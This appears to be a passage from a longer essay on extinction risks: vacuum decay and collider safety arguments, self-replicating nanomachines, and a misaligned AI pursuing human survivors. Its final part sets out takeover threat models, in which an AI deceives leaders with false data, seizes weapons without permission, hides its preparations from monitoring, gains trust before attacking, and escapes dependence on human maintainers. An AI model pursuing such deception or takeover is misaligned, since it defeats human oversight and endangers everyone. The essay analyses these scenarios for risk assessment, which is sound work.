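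This is a strong objection to using the record to estimate the risk of collapse, since nearly all of the record predates civilisation. It matters less for extinction. Many people today are still subsistence farmers, unlike in the future Baum imagines, where nobody is and a collapse leaves people unable to feed themselves. Humans also live in many more places than they did 74,000 years ago. Modern conditions would make natural extinction more likely overall only if they added more danger than these advantages remove. Faster travel might do that by spreading disease, and nuclear weapons might if a government mistook an impact for an attack, but in both cases most of the added risk would come from human activity.

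## Vacuum decay and accidents in particle physics

Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that nothing made of atoms could survive. It would kill people living on Mars as well as everyone on Earth, while an impact that boiled Earth's oceans would kill only those on Earth. Physicists have studied whether vacuum decay could happen naturally and whether a particle collider could trigger it. They have also studied two other ways a collider might conceivably destroy the Earth.

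### What a false vacuum is

In modern physics, empty space is full of fields. One of them, the Higgs field, gives electrons and other elementary particles their mass. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues compare the possible states of empty space to the liquid and solid phases of water in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. Space settles into a low-energy state as a ball comes to rest in a hollow, but the hollow could be halfway up a mountain rather than at the lowest point. If a state with even less energy exists beyond a barrier, our present state is a false vacuum, and the lowest state is the true vacuum.

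A ball stays in its hollow until something pushes it over the rim. A quantum field can occasionally get through a barrier without enough energy to go over it, which physicists call tunnelling. This would happen first in a tiny region and create a bubble of true vacuum. The change releases energy inside the bubble, but the bubble's wall costs energy. *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* gives the size at which the two balance:

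(4/3)π*R*³*ε* = 4π*R*²*σ*

Here *R* is the bubble's radius, *ε* is the energy released per unit of volume, and *σ* is the energy needed to form each unit of wall area. The energy released equals the energy needed to form the wall when *R* = 3*σ*/*ε*. Doubling the radius multiplies the energy released by eight but the energy needed for the wall by only four, so a bubble of this size keeps growing. The surplus energy drives the wall outwards at nearly the speed of light.

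Inside the bubble, particles would have very different masses and atoms could not exist. In 1980 the physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia included gravity in the calculation and found that, if we live in a false vacuum, the space inside the bubble would also collapse.

A bunker could not protect anyone from vacuum decay, because the expanding bubble would destroy the atoms in the bunker's walls too. Nobody would have time to react, since light from the bubble would arrive barely ahead of it. Space colonies would survive only if the expansion of the universe had already carried them too far away for the bubble to reach.

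### What the Higgs boson and top quark imply

The Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, lets physicists calculate whether our vacuum is the lowest state. When the Higgs field is very strong, its energy density is roughly:

*V*(*h*) ≈ ¼ *λ*(*h*) × *h*⁴

Here *h* is the strength of the field and *λ* measures how strongly the field interacts with itself. The value of *λ* changes with *h*, and the top quark, the heaviest known particle, lowers *λ*. If *λ* falls far enough below zero, a state with less energy than ours exists at very high *h*.

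The measured values put our vacuum close to the dividing line. *Stability of the Higgs Potential in the Standard Model and Beyond* (Steudtner, 2024) calculates how much each value would have to change to make the vacuum completely stable. The masses are in GeV, a unit slightly larger than the mass of a proton.

| Quantity | Measured value | Needed for stability | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
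| Higgs boson mass | 125.20 ± 0.11 | Above 127.85 | 24 |
| Top quark mass, from collision rates | 172.4 ± 0.7 | Below 171.10 | 1.9 |
| Top quark mass, from simulations fitted to data | 172.57 ± 0.29 | Below 171.10 | 5.1 |
| Strength of the strong nuclear force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | Above 0.1213 | 3.7 |

The best estimates suggest that the vacuum is metastable, meaning it is false but long-lived. The second top quark measurement seems to rule out stability, but the mass used in simulations may differ from the mass in the theory by about 0.5 GeV. Baer and Barger conclude in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) that whether the vacuum is stable depends on which measurement one uses. Hiller, Höhne and colleagues estimate in *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (2024) that measurements two to three times as precise would settle the question.

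### How long our vacuum should last

Even if our vacuum is false, it would probably outlast the stars. In *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017) calculated a lifetime of 10^161 years and were 95% confident that it was more than 10^65 years. In the version published in 2018, they lowered these figures to 10^139 and 10^58 years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Even a lifetime of 10^58 years would make the chance of decay about 1 in 10^56 per century.

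*Higgs criticality in and beyond the Standard Model* (2024) reports a calculation including gravity that puts the lifetime of our vacuum at 10^983 years, with a range from 10^553 to 10^2393. The estimates vary so much because small changes in the Higgs self-coupling *λ* change the lifetime enormously. *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM* (2025) calculates the chance that our vacuum would already have decayed using the factor exp(−1/(6|*a*|)), where *a* is roughly the most negative value of *λ* divided by 16π². This factor is about 10^−724 if *a* is −0.0001 and about 10^−362 if *a* is −0.0002.

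All these lifetimes depend on the Standard Model holding at energies far beyond those any experiment has reached. Undiscovered particles could make the vacuum completely stable or shorten its life, so the calculation alone cannot rule out a much higher risk.

### The argument from cosmic rays

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States in 2000, some people feared that its collisions might trigger vacuum decay. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had already proposed a way to test for this risk in 1983. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, collide with one another naturally. If such collisions could trigger vacuum decay, one of them should have done so long ago.

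The argument works only if the natural collisions resemble those in the machine. *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* reports that the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov rejected an early version because nobody had collided two lead nuclei. Hut and Rees therefore counted collisions between heavy nuclei as well as between protons, including every collision near enough and long enough ago for a resulting bubble to have reached us.

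Jaffe and colleagues updated the count to about 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. They expected about 2 × 10^11 collisions in RHIC's lifetime, which gives a limit of:

(2 × 10^11) / 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36

RHIC collides gold nuclei, which are much rarer in cosmic rays, and the limit for them is 2 × 10^−26. Theory also suggests that collisions are a poor way to start a bubble. According to *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023), a collision can supply the energy, but it is extremely unlikely to take the form a bubble needs.

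### Why survival alone proves little

The cosmic-ray argument relies on the fact that we are still here, so it has the same selection bias as humanity's survival record. Tegmark and Bostrom point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that vacuum decay could destroy a typical region of space every 10,000 years and we might have been extremely lucky.

For most cosmic disasters, astronomers can avoid this bias by looking at other planets and stars, whose destruction would not have killed us. This does not work for vacuum decay, because we would see another star destroyed only at the moment the bubble reached us.

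Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's date of formation instead. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. If regions survive for an average time *τ*, the chance that one lasts until time *t* after the Big Bang is exp(−*t*/*τ*). The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If *τ* were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times as likely to last 5 billion years as 9.1 billion, so we should expect to find ourselves on a much older planet.

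They combined this formula with an estimate of when habitable planets formed. They concluded with 95% confidence that *τ* is more than 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence that it is more than 1.1 billion. The second figure implies a risk of at most about 1 in 11 million per century, far below the limit from humanity's own survival record.

They also assumed, following Jaffe and colleagues, that such disasters would occur naturally at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would cause them. On that assumption, the risk from colliders is at most 1 in 10^12 per year.

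*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the Earth's date of formation cannot be used to limit the estimated rate of planetary disasters in general. Hostile robots, for example, would be more likely to attack an existing planet than a place where one had yet to form. The objection matters less for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region of space whether or not it contained a planet yet.

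### Strangelets and black holes

Strange matter is a hypothetical material made of three kinds of quark instead of the two in ordinary nuclei. A small lump of it is called a strangelet. If a collider made a strangelet that absorbed nearby nuclei and kept growing, it could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Jaffe and colleagues list four conditions for this, each of which they consider unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, strangelets would have to last long enough, their stable form would need a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them.

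The Moon provides further evidence, since it has survived about 10^28 collisions between cosmic-ray iron and iron on its surface. But a strangelet made this way would be moving fast and might break up before it stopped, while one made in a collider could be almost at rest. The physicist Adrian Kent examined several such loopholes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), but noted that they do not weaken the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

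A microscopic black hole could in principle swallow the Earth if it survived long enough. Jaffe and colleagues estimated, using deliberately generous assumptions, that gravity in RHIC's collisions is about 10^22 times too weak to create one. But later theories with extra dimensions suggested that the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, might make black holes.

In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made in a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. Several theories predict that these black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and already destroyed it. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic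 rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

### How small a risk is acceptable

A group at CERN had calculated that RHIC's chance of destroying the Earth with a strangelet was below 2 × 10^−8 over ten years, and called this limit safe. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this limit by the world population of about six billion to get up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

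Kent compared the limit with British policy on nuclear waste, which aims to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 1 in 10^15 per year. He suggests about 1 in 10^22 if future generations count equally. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit for colliders, which they call reassuringly small, is 1,000 times higher than the 1 in 10^15 figure.

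Kent considers the reply that the benefits of physics experiments might justify some risk. He also considers the argument that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, and answers that one danger does not justify adding another. His calculation shows that the limits were too weak to prove RHIC safe, not that it was dangerous. Kent says that if current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero.

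### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for Bostrom's point that an analysis yielding a tiny probability may itself be flawed. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that a safety report's argument is sound, the report gives only P(*X* | *A*), and the full probability is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

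Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Then:

P(*X*) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6

The full probability is about one in a million, 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. A smaller figure in the report would therefore barely change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Even with that figure, the same chances of a flaw would give a full probability of about one in a million.

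Serious mistakes do happen. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny given to the leading ones. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the survival bias in its safety case. Calculations of the vacuum's lifetime can be wrong too. *State-of-the-Art Calculation of the Decay Rate of Electroweak Vacuum in Standard Model* (2017) reports several disagreements with another team's work, which together changed the decay rate by a factor of about 10^65.

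The chance of disaster if the safety argument fails is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is, and they offer 1 in 1,000 only as an illustration. The true number could be far lower, because a mistake in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger. Several independent arguments give more assurance than one, because a disaster would require all of them to fail. This strengthens Giddings and Mangano's case, although a single misunderstanding of physics could still undermine more than one of their arguments.

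### Where vacuum decay ranks

If a bubble of vacuum decay reached Earth, the chance of extinction would be effectively 100%, so the chance of extinction from vacuum decay equals the chance that a bubble reaches us. Food stores, remote islands and the number of surviving groups make no difference.

Two separate arguments suggest that this chance is tiny. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance (an invented figure) that the Standard Model calculation is badly wrong. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit does not depend on that calculation, so the risk from natural decay would still be at most 1 in 11 million per century. Multiplying the two probabilities gives at most about 1 in a billion per century. Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets is 1 in a million, about 1,000 times higher, although it also includes outcomes short of extinction. Vacuum decay therefore belongs near the bottom of an extinction-only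 ranking, even though nobody could survive it.

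## Self-replicating machines that consume the biosphere

Some engineers have imagined "grey goo", microscopic machines that take living things apart and use the carbon to build copies of themselves until nothing on Earth is left alive. Unlike vacuum decay, this process would take time, so people might be able to stop it or shelter from it. Nobody has built such a machine, and chemists disagree about whether anyone could.

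### From grey goo to ecophagy

In a 1972 lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted that people would learn to build self-reproducing machines within the next century (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed an assembler, a machine smaller than a living cell with an arm that would put molecules in place one at a time. He warned that if an assembler could copy itself outdoors, its descendants might spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days, and that a laboratory accident could start the process. The book gave the idea only two paragraphs and a footnote, but magazines soon made it famous, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*.

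Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated how fast self-replicating machines could consume the biosphere. He renamed the scenario "global ecophagy", from the Greek for eating, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He thought an accident highly unlikely, because designing a machine that could digest every kind of living matter would take a long and deliberate effort.

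### How many doublings it would take

Drexler imagined an assembler in a bottle of chemicals, copying itself every 1,000 seconds. Each copy would also copy itself, so the number of machines would double 36 times in ten hours, to more than 68 billion. If the chemicals lasted, the machines would together weigh a ton in less than a day.

Freitas's smallest machine has about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10^−18 kg. He estimated that everything alive weighs about 5 × 10^15 kg, of which 23% is carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10^15 kg of machines. The number of doublings is then:

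*n* = log2(1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^−18) ≈ 109

If each doubling took 100 seconds, the machines would need about three hours to consume the biosphere. Freitas calculates about two hours because his formula includes work done by the parts of unfinished machines.

So few doublings are needed because each one adds as many machines as already exist. Ten doublings before the end, the machines would have only a thousandth of their final mass. Starting with a machine a million times heavier would save just 20 doublings.

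The same arithmetic applies to bacteria. The fastest double every 15 to 20 minutes, so the descendants of a single cell could outweigh the biosphere within two days if nothing limited their growth. In practice, each species is limited because it can digest only certain foods and survive only in certain conditions. Freitas therefore asked what would slow down a machine that could consume anything.

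### Energy, materials and speed of spread

Living matter would give the machines both carbon and fuel. On land, each square metre holds about 10 kg of it on average, containing roughly ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to the same area in a day. Ordinary rock has very little usable energy, so the machines could not consume the Earth's crust. They might not be able to convert all the living matter either, because diamond-like parts contain more energy than the material used to make them. The machines would have to burn some of the living matter to make up the difference.

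Some elements would be scarce. Sulphur makes up as much as 8% of the machine parts designed by 2000, but only 0.2% of the human body. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying take up to 41 times as long, or about five days instead of three hours. A better design might need less of it.

The machines would also need about a month to cover the world from a single starting point, drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second. This would slow the spread after an accident, but someone who deliberately released them in many places could largely avoid the delay.

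### Waste heat

Heat sets the strictest limit on how fast the machines could work. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that building 1 kg of machinery would release about 100 million joules. If the machines worked too fast, this heat would build up and cook the biomass they consume.

To find the maximum speed, Freitas treats the Earth as a nearly black ball without greenhouse gases. At a temperature of *T* kelvins, it radiates about 2.8 × 10^7 × *T*^4 watts. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10^17 watts, which keeps the ball at 281 kelvins, or 8°C. If the machines warmed it by 4°C, to 285 kelvins, the extra heat escaping to space would be:

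(2.8 × 10^7 × 285^4) − (1.75 × 10^17) ≈ 10^16 watts

Freitas's figures imply that the machines' last doubling would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. Releasing that energy at 10^16 watts would take 5 × 10^7 seconds. He concludes that the machines would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere.

This rough estimate has two errors that partly cancel out. It leaves out the earlier doublings, which would take about as long again. But it also applies Drexler's figure to all living matter, although only about a ninth of that mass would become machines in the last doubling. Correcting both errors would give about five months.

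Faster machines would make the world hotter. Freitas calculates that consuming the biosphere would take about seven months if the surface reached 27°C. Heat would not limit the machines' doubling until they had consumed 0.001% of living matter, so the last 17 doublings would take up nearly all the time. At 100°C the last doubling would take about 12 days, but water would boil, and the machines could no longer use chemistry that depends on it.

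The machines therefore could not consume the biosphere both quickly and secretly. Satellites would almost certainly detect an output of 10^16 watts, which is about 20 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, or roughly five times the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. Slower machines might avoid detection from space, but they would need many years, and people could still find them by taking samples. If they removed less than about 0.4% to 10% of living matter each year, new growth might replace what they consumed.

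A far more efficient machine could escape this limit. Drexler thought the heat might in theory fall to a thousandth of his usual figure, and the last doubling could then take less than 20 minutes without boiling the water. Freitas knew of no design that could be this efficient.

### Whether anyone could stop it

Freitas concludes that every scenario he examined leaves time for a defence, but this defence would consist largely of other tiny machines, built in advance and ready to disable the first ones. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in 2000 that such a shield might itself attack the biosphere. Without a shield, people could detect the machines' heat from space and still have no way to stop them.

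There could also be little warning. One of Freitas's variants is a machine that grows in the air and blocks out the sun. In his fastest case, about 3.5 hours pass between the first 1% of dimming and complete darkness. He expects sensitive dust monitors to detect the threat sooner, but they would have to be installed beforehand.

Freitas recommended watching the Earth's surface continuously with infrared satellites and banning experiments with machines that could forage for themselves. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he and Merkle oppose a wider ban on molecular nanotechnology because they think it would fail and mainly hold back responsible groups working on defences.

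### Islands, the deep sea and sealed bunkers

Machines that drifted on the wind could reach any island, even one that had closed its ports. Freitas estimates that the oceans hold only 0.02% of the world's living matter, so the machines would find little to consume there, but they would only need to cross the water to reach land.

He also considers machines that could grow on the seabed, using the carbon in methane deposits and seawater, before they spread to land. He calculates that their heat would be detectable before they had used a billionth of the ocean's carbon. Other machines might build themselves from rock and run on sunlight, but they would take at least 2.6 years to match the mass of living things.

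A submarine's crew might be safe until they surfaced, because the steel hull would give the machines neither carbon nor fuel. A bunker would stay sealed only if the machines could not eat through any part of it. Freitas suggests that simpler machines could live on tyres, asphalt, textiles or cable insulation, so they might also eat through a rubber door seal. They could also eat the plastic of Horn's inflatable shelter, which is meant to protect against mirror bacteria. A good filter could catch even the smallest machine, which is about 120 nanometres across, roughly the size of a virus, but only if the machine could not eat the filter.

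People in sealed shelters would eventually have no crops, animals or fish left outside. They could still breathe, since burning the biosphere would use only about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air. But they would have to grow food indoors from stored seeds, in sealed rooms, for as long as working machines remained outside. Machines that used living matter as fuel would run out of it, though some might lie dormant until somebody planted a field, and solar-powered machines could keep running.

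Machines that consumed the whole biosphere would probably kill everyone, even without searching for survivors. Existing refuges could only delay the last deaths, because their food would run out. The chance of extinction therefore depends mostly on whether anyone could build such machines and would want to.

### Phoenix and Drexler's reply

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that useful molecular manufacturing does not need machines that can live on their own. A factory small enough to sit on a desk could hold its tiny tools in fixed positions and supply them with specially prepared chemicals. It could make parts for another factory, but a tool that broke loose could not move around, digest a leaf or copy itself.

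Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, adds that such systems would be simpler and more efficient than self-replicating ones. Manufacturers would therefore have no reason to add the ability to live in the wild, so ecophagy would have to be deliberate. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to ban dangerous replicators, but they worried more about ordinary weapons made with the same technology, which would be easier to build and more attractive to armies.

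This makes an accident much less likely but does not rule out sabotage. A saboteur would need great technical skill and have to accept dying with everyone else, unless it was something like an AI that did not depend on living things. Thorstad's doubts about who would want to use such a biological weapon apply here too.

### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, called the machines "an impossible, childish fantasy" in 2000, in remarks reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*. The following year he gave two reasons in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. A machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and there would be no room for them. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were moving.

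In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, an exchange of letters introduced by Rudy Baum (2003), Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours during the reaction. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, also work without fingers.

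Smalley replied that the enzymes we know work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or crystals of silicon. Without water, he said, Drexler would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered. Drexler said that precise positioning would do much of an enzyme's work by preventing unwanted encounters between molecules. Smalley still thought that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

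*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that Smalley's two objections apply to mechanical chemistry, not to self-replication. Bacteria already copy themselves, and mirror bacteria might escape many of the predators that limit ordinary bacteria. So even if Smalley is right about Drexler's machines, other dangerous replicators may still be possible.

The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* raises further problems for machines without water inside. Their parts would clump together because the forces that make surfaces stick are relatively stronger at such a small scale. A vacuum inside would be even worse, since gas would leak in whenever the machine took in material, and pumping it out might use too much energy.

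### Molecular manufacturing in 2025 and 2026

Forty years after Drexler's book, a molecular factory is still "a long-term goal", according to *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026). But researchers have begun to build very small structures by mechanical placement. In 2025, a group at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose papers list Freitas and Merkle as co-authors, described its method. Molecules standing upright on a surface serve as tools, and researchers lower a flat silicon chip towards one of them. In a successful transfer, a pair of carbon atoms bonds to the chip and breaks away from the tool as the chip moves back.

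Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used this method at −269°C to arrange 18 carbon atoms in an X (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). They also built short carbon chains, and each type of step succeeded 84% to 97% of the time. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that removes single silicon atoms. It worked in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at −196°C, and the team removed about ten atoms in a row.

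These experiments support Drexler on one point, because they form and break chosen bonds in a vacuum without water or enzymes. But there are still as few reliable reactions as Smalley expected.

Freitas's smallest replicator would have almost four million times as many atoms as the X. Placing its atoms two at a time would take 35 million steps, so even one error per million steps would leave about 35 mistakes in every machine. Cowie and colleagues report a success rate of 97% at best, or about 30,000 errors per million steps. A replicator would also have to find its own raw materials and work outdoors in warm, wet and dirty conditions, while CBN's tools need extreme cold and an almost perfect vacuum.

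## A misaligned AI that pursues survivors

Self-replicating machines would kill people by consuming everything around them. An AI with the goal of killing everyone could also identify survivors and pursue them. Whether any AI would have this goal is a separate question from whether it could succeed.

### What pursuit changes

Having many separate refuges protects humanity much less against an AI that pursues survivors than against disease. An infection that reaches one remote island has little effect on the next, but an AI that learned to spot cooking fires from satellites could use that method everywhere, and hundreds of groups might die for the same reason.

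Survivors also can't rely on waiting out the danger. Their stored food may outlast fallout or dust, but a pursuer can keep looking. Suppose it finds and kills 1% of the surviving groups each year (an invented figure). Each group would then have a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If 800 groups survived the first attack, as in Rodriguez's example, about 290 would remain after a century, and the chance that any remained after a thousand years would be about 3%.

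This calculation leaves out births. If the number of survivors grew by 2.2% a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, and they kept forming new groups, they would multiply faster than this pursuer could kill them. To kill them all, it would have to find more than about 2% of them each year. If their number grew by 0.8% a year, the growth rate in the basic Neanderthal model, finding 1% a year would be enough. A growing population would also be easier to find.

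A misaligned AI could attack again by other means if its first attack left survivors. If a disease left 820,000 people alive and each later attack killed 90% of those remaining, six more attacks would bring the expected number of survivors below one. In practice, each attack would probably be harder than the last, because the people who were easiest to find would already be dead.

### RAND's three scenarios

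In May 2025, Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They hypothesized that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat, because humans are so adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They examined nuclear weapons, pathogens, and gases that warm the climate far more strongly than carbon dioxide.

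The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, describes three ways the team considered that an AI might start a nuclear war. A government could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or it could take control without permission. None of these led to extinction. Vermeer writes that the world's warheads could not irradiate all farmland, and that even explosions over the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

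The team could not decide whether a pathogen was likely to cause human extinction, but would not rule it out. An AI would have to complete every stage of a biological attack, using human helpers or very capable robots, before it started looking for isolated communities.

The potent greenhouse gases came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes, less than the plastic people make each year, could make all of Earth too hot to live on. The gases would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The Sociable quotes the team calling this "a true extinction threat", but also saying it was unclear what an AI would contribute. The attacker would have to hide a huge industrial effort from international monitoring. If it succeeded, it would hardly need to pursue anyone, because the heat would reach every refuge and outlast the supplies there.

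The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that would do the killing
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. The last one matters most for pursuing survivors, because power stations and data centres would lose their staff as people died, and an AI that depended on those workers would shut down while isolated communities were still alive.

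RAND's assessments of single weapons probably understate what an attacker could do with several, and its team accepts that a capable attacker might combine them. For example, a pathogen might not need to stay more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then destroyed the remaining population centres. But the attacker would still have to find the groups too small to justify using a warhead.

### The Observatory's reply

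The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that the RAND team should have considered how an AI could take control before considering how it could kill everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000. An AI could win control in the same way, perhaps using propaganda and hired workers, and could then kill everyone by any method and over any length of time.

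The Observatory also sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND chose. A reader of the post answered that even a superhuman attacker would have a limited set of tools, and asked for a concrete example. Another objection was that control over people does not make nuclear weapons deadlier. The Observatory replied that a ruler can order some people to kill others, or have them build a weapon under a false pretext. It added that an AI would have billions of years to finish.

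The Dutch example supports the claim about control better than the claim about extinction. During five years of occupation, the Nazis and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, but thousands survived in hiding. The occupiers controlled the country and still did not find everyone they were hunting. However, those people survived because Allied armies ended the occupation. If an AI controlled the whole world, nobody outside could rescue the people in hiding, and their descendants would have to stay hidden too.

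The two sides also imagine events in a different order. RAND's attacker starts killing while people still run the power stations, so it risks cutting off its own power. The Observatory's attacker could keep people working until robots had replaced them. It would then have a working economy with which to search for the last hidden groups, though they would be no easier to find.

### Why an attack might fail

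*Extinction Attacks* (2026), a Substack essay, describes the risks an AI would take by attacking. A weapon meant to kill billions might kill only 100 million. Governments would then probably shut down the AI responsible and hunt for every copy of it. Longer preparation would make failure less likely but give people more time to discover the plan.

An AI that attacked humanity successfully could also destroy itself. Nuclear strikes on cities would destroy many of the data centres it ran on, and much of the surviving hardware would wear out within a few years. Replacing it would take mines, chip factories, transport and electricity, which now depend on a large workforce in many countries. The essay estimates that the AI would have to take over the running of power grids within hours or days and the rest of the supply chain within a few years. It would need robots or obedient human workers to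 do this.

An AI that cared about its own survival might therefore prefer to bargain with people, pursue its goals in secret, or gain their trust over several decades. It could also stop well before killing everyone, once people were too weak to threaten it. One scenario the essay cites leaves 3% of humanity alive, or about 250 million people today.

These arguments count heavily against an early attack. They are weaker against an AI that waits, because all three alternatives leave it free to attack later, and gradual takeover would reduce both the risk to the AI and the resources it would need. They also apply less to an AI whose main goal is human extinction, since it might accept its own destruction, but it would still fail if it shut down before everyone was dead.

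### Routes that need no single hostile AI

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible disasters by who intends to kill: a state, an institution, a few individuals, an AI, or no one. It illustrates each case with a short story.

In the story about states, governments program drone fleets to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses a line, and their automatic responses escalate into a world war. In another story, robotics companies fight their own governments until one company releases a pathogen, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine. In the story about individuals, terrorists rehearse an attack in a realistic simulation of the world until they have corrected the mistakes in their plan. In the unintentional case, robots take over the economy and gain political rights. Solar panels and other equipment for machines replace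 farmland because they are more profitable, and people starve.

The stories show that a disaster would not need one AI with a plan, but some explain extinction better than others. Critch and Tsimerman count the death of "all or almost all" humans as omnicide. The wars between drones, the wars between companies and the famine all end with most or almost all people dead. Only the story about a hostile AI describes what happens to the last survivors. There, the AI builds an economy that no longer needs people, then uses the whole biosphere, including humans, as fuel and building material.

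Critch has argued that industry alone could cause human extinction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes his estimate of an additional 50% chance that people gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction through pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or all three. This conflicts with RAND's finding that extinction is implausible unless somebody intends it, but RAND examined three specific methods, and the growth of a machine economy was not one of them.

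The disagreement depends on how far such an economy would spread. If it took over only the best farmland, people could still live on mountains and small islands. The AISafety.info page *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that the economy might stop growing only when it ran short of matter and energy, and that waste heat could scorch the Earth long before then.

Freitas's simple heat calculation gives a rough idea of how much growth this would take. People now use about 2 × 10^13 watts. Nine doublings would raise that to 10^16 watts, enough to warm the planet by about 4°C, and three more would warm it by over 25°C. At 3% growth a year, 12 doublings would take almost 300 years, but an economy that doubled every year would need only 12. The extra energy would have to come from a source such as nuclear fusion, because solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed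 the Earth anyway.

### Species that humans hunted to extinction

Nobody can test whether an AI could find every human, but people have hunted other animals to extinction, including the moa of New Zealand, the elephant birds of Madagascar, the dodo and Steller's sea cow (*Scientists' warning*, a review of threats to island wildlife). In New Zealand, hunting and forest fires caused widespread extinctions in less than two centuries (*Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens*). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, treats such extinctions as evidence of what a more intelligent competitor could do to us.

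However, most of these hunters wanted food or fur. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006), in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*, explain why hunting for profit normally stops before the last animal is dead. In the standard model, hunters break even when the number of animals falls to:

*x* = *c* / (*p* × *q*)

Here *c* is the cost of a day's hunting, *p* is the price of one animal, and *q* is the share of the population that a day's hunting catches. Suppose a day costs $100, an animal sells for $10, and hunters catch 1% of the population in a day. Hunting is no longer profitable when 1,000 animals are left, and the species can recover.

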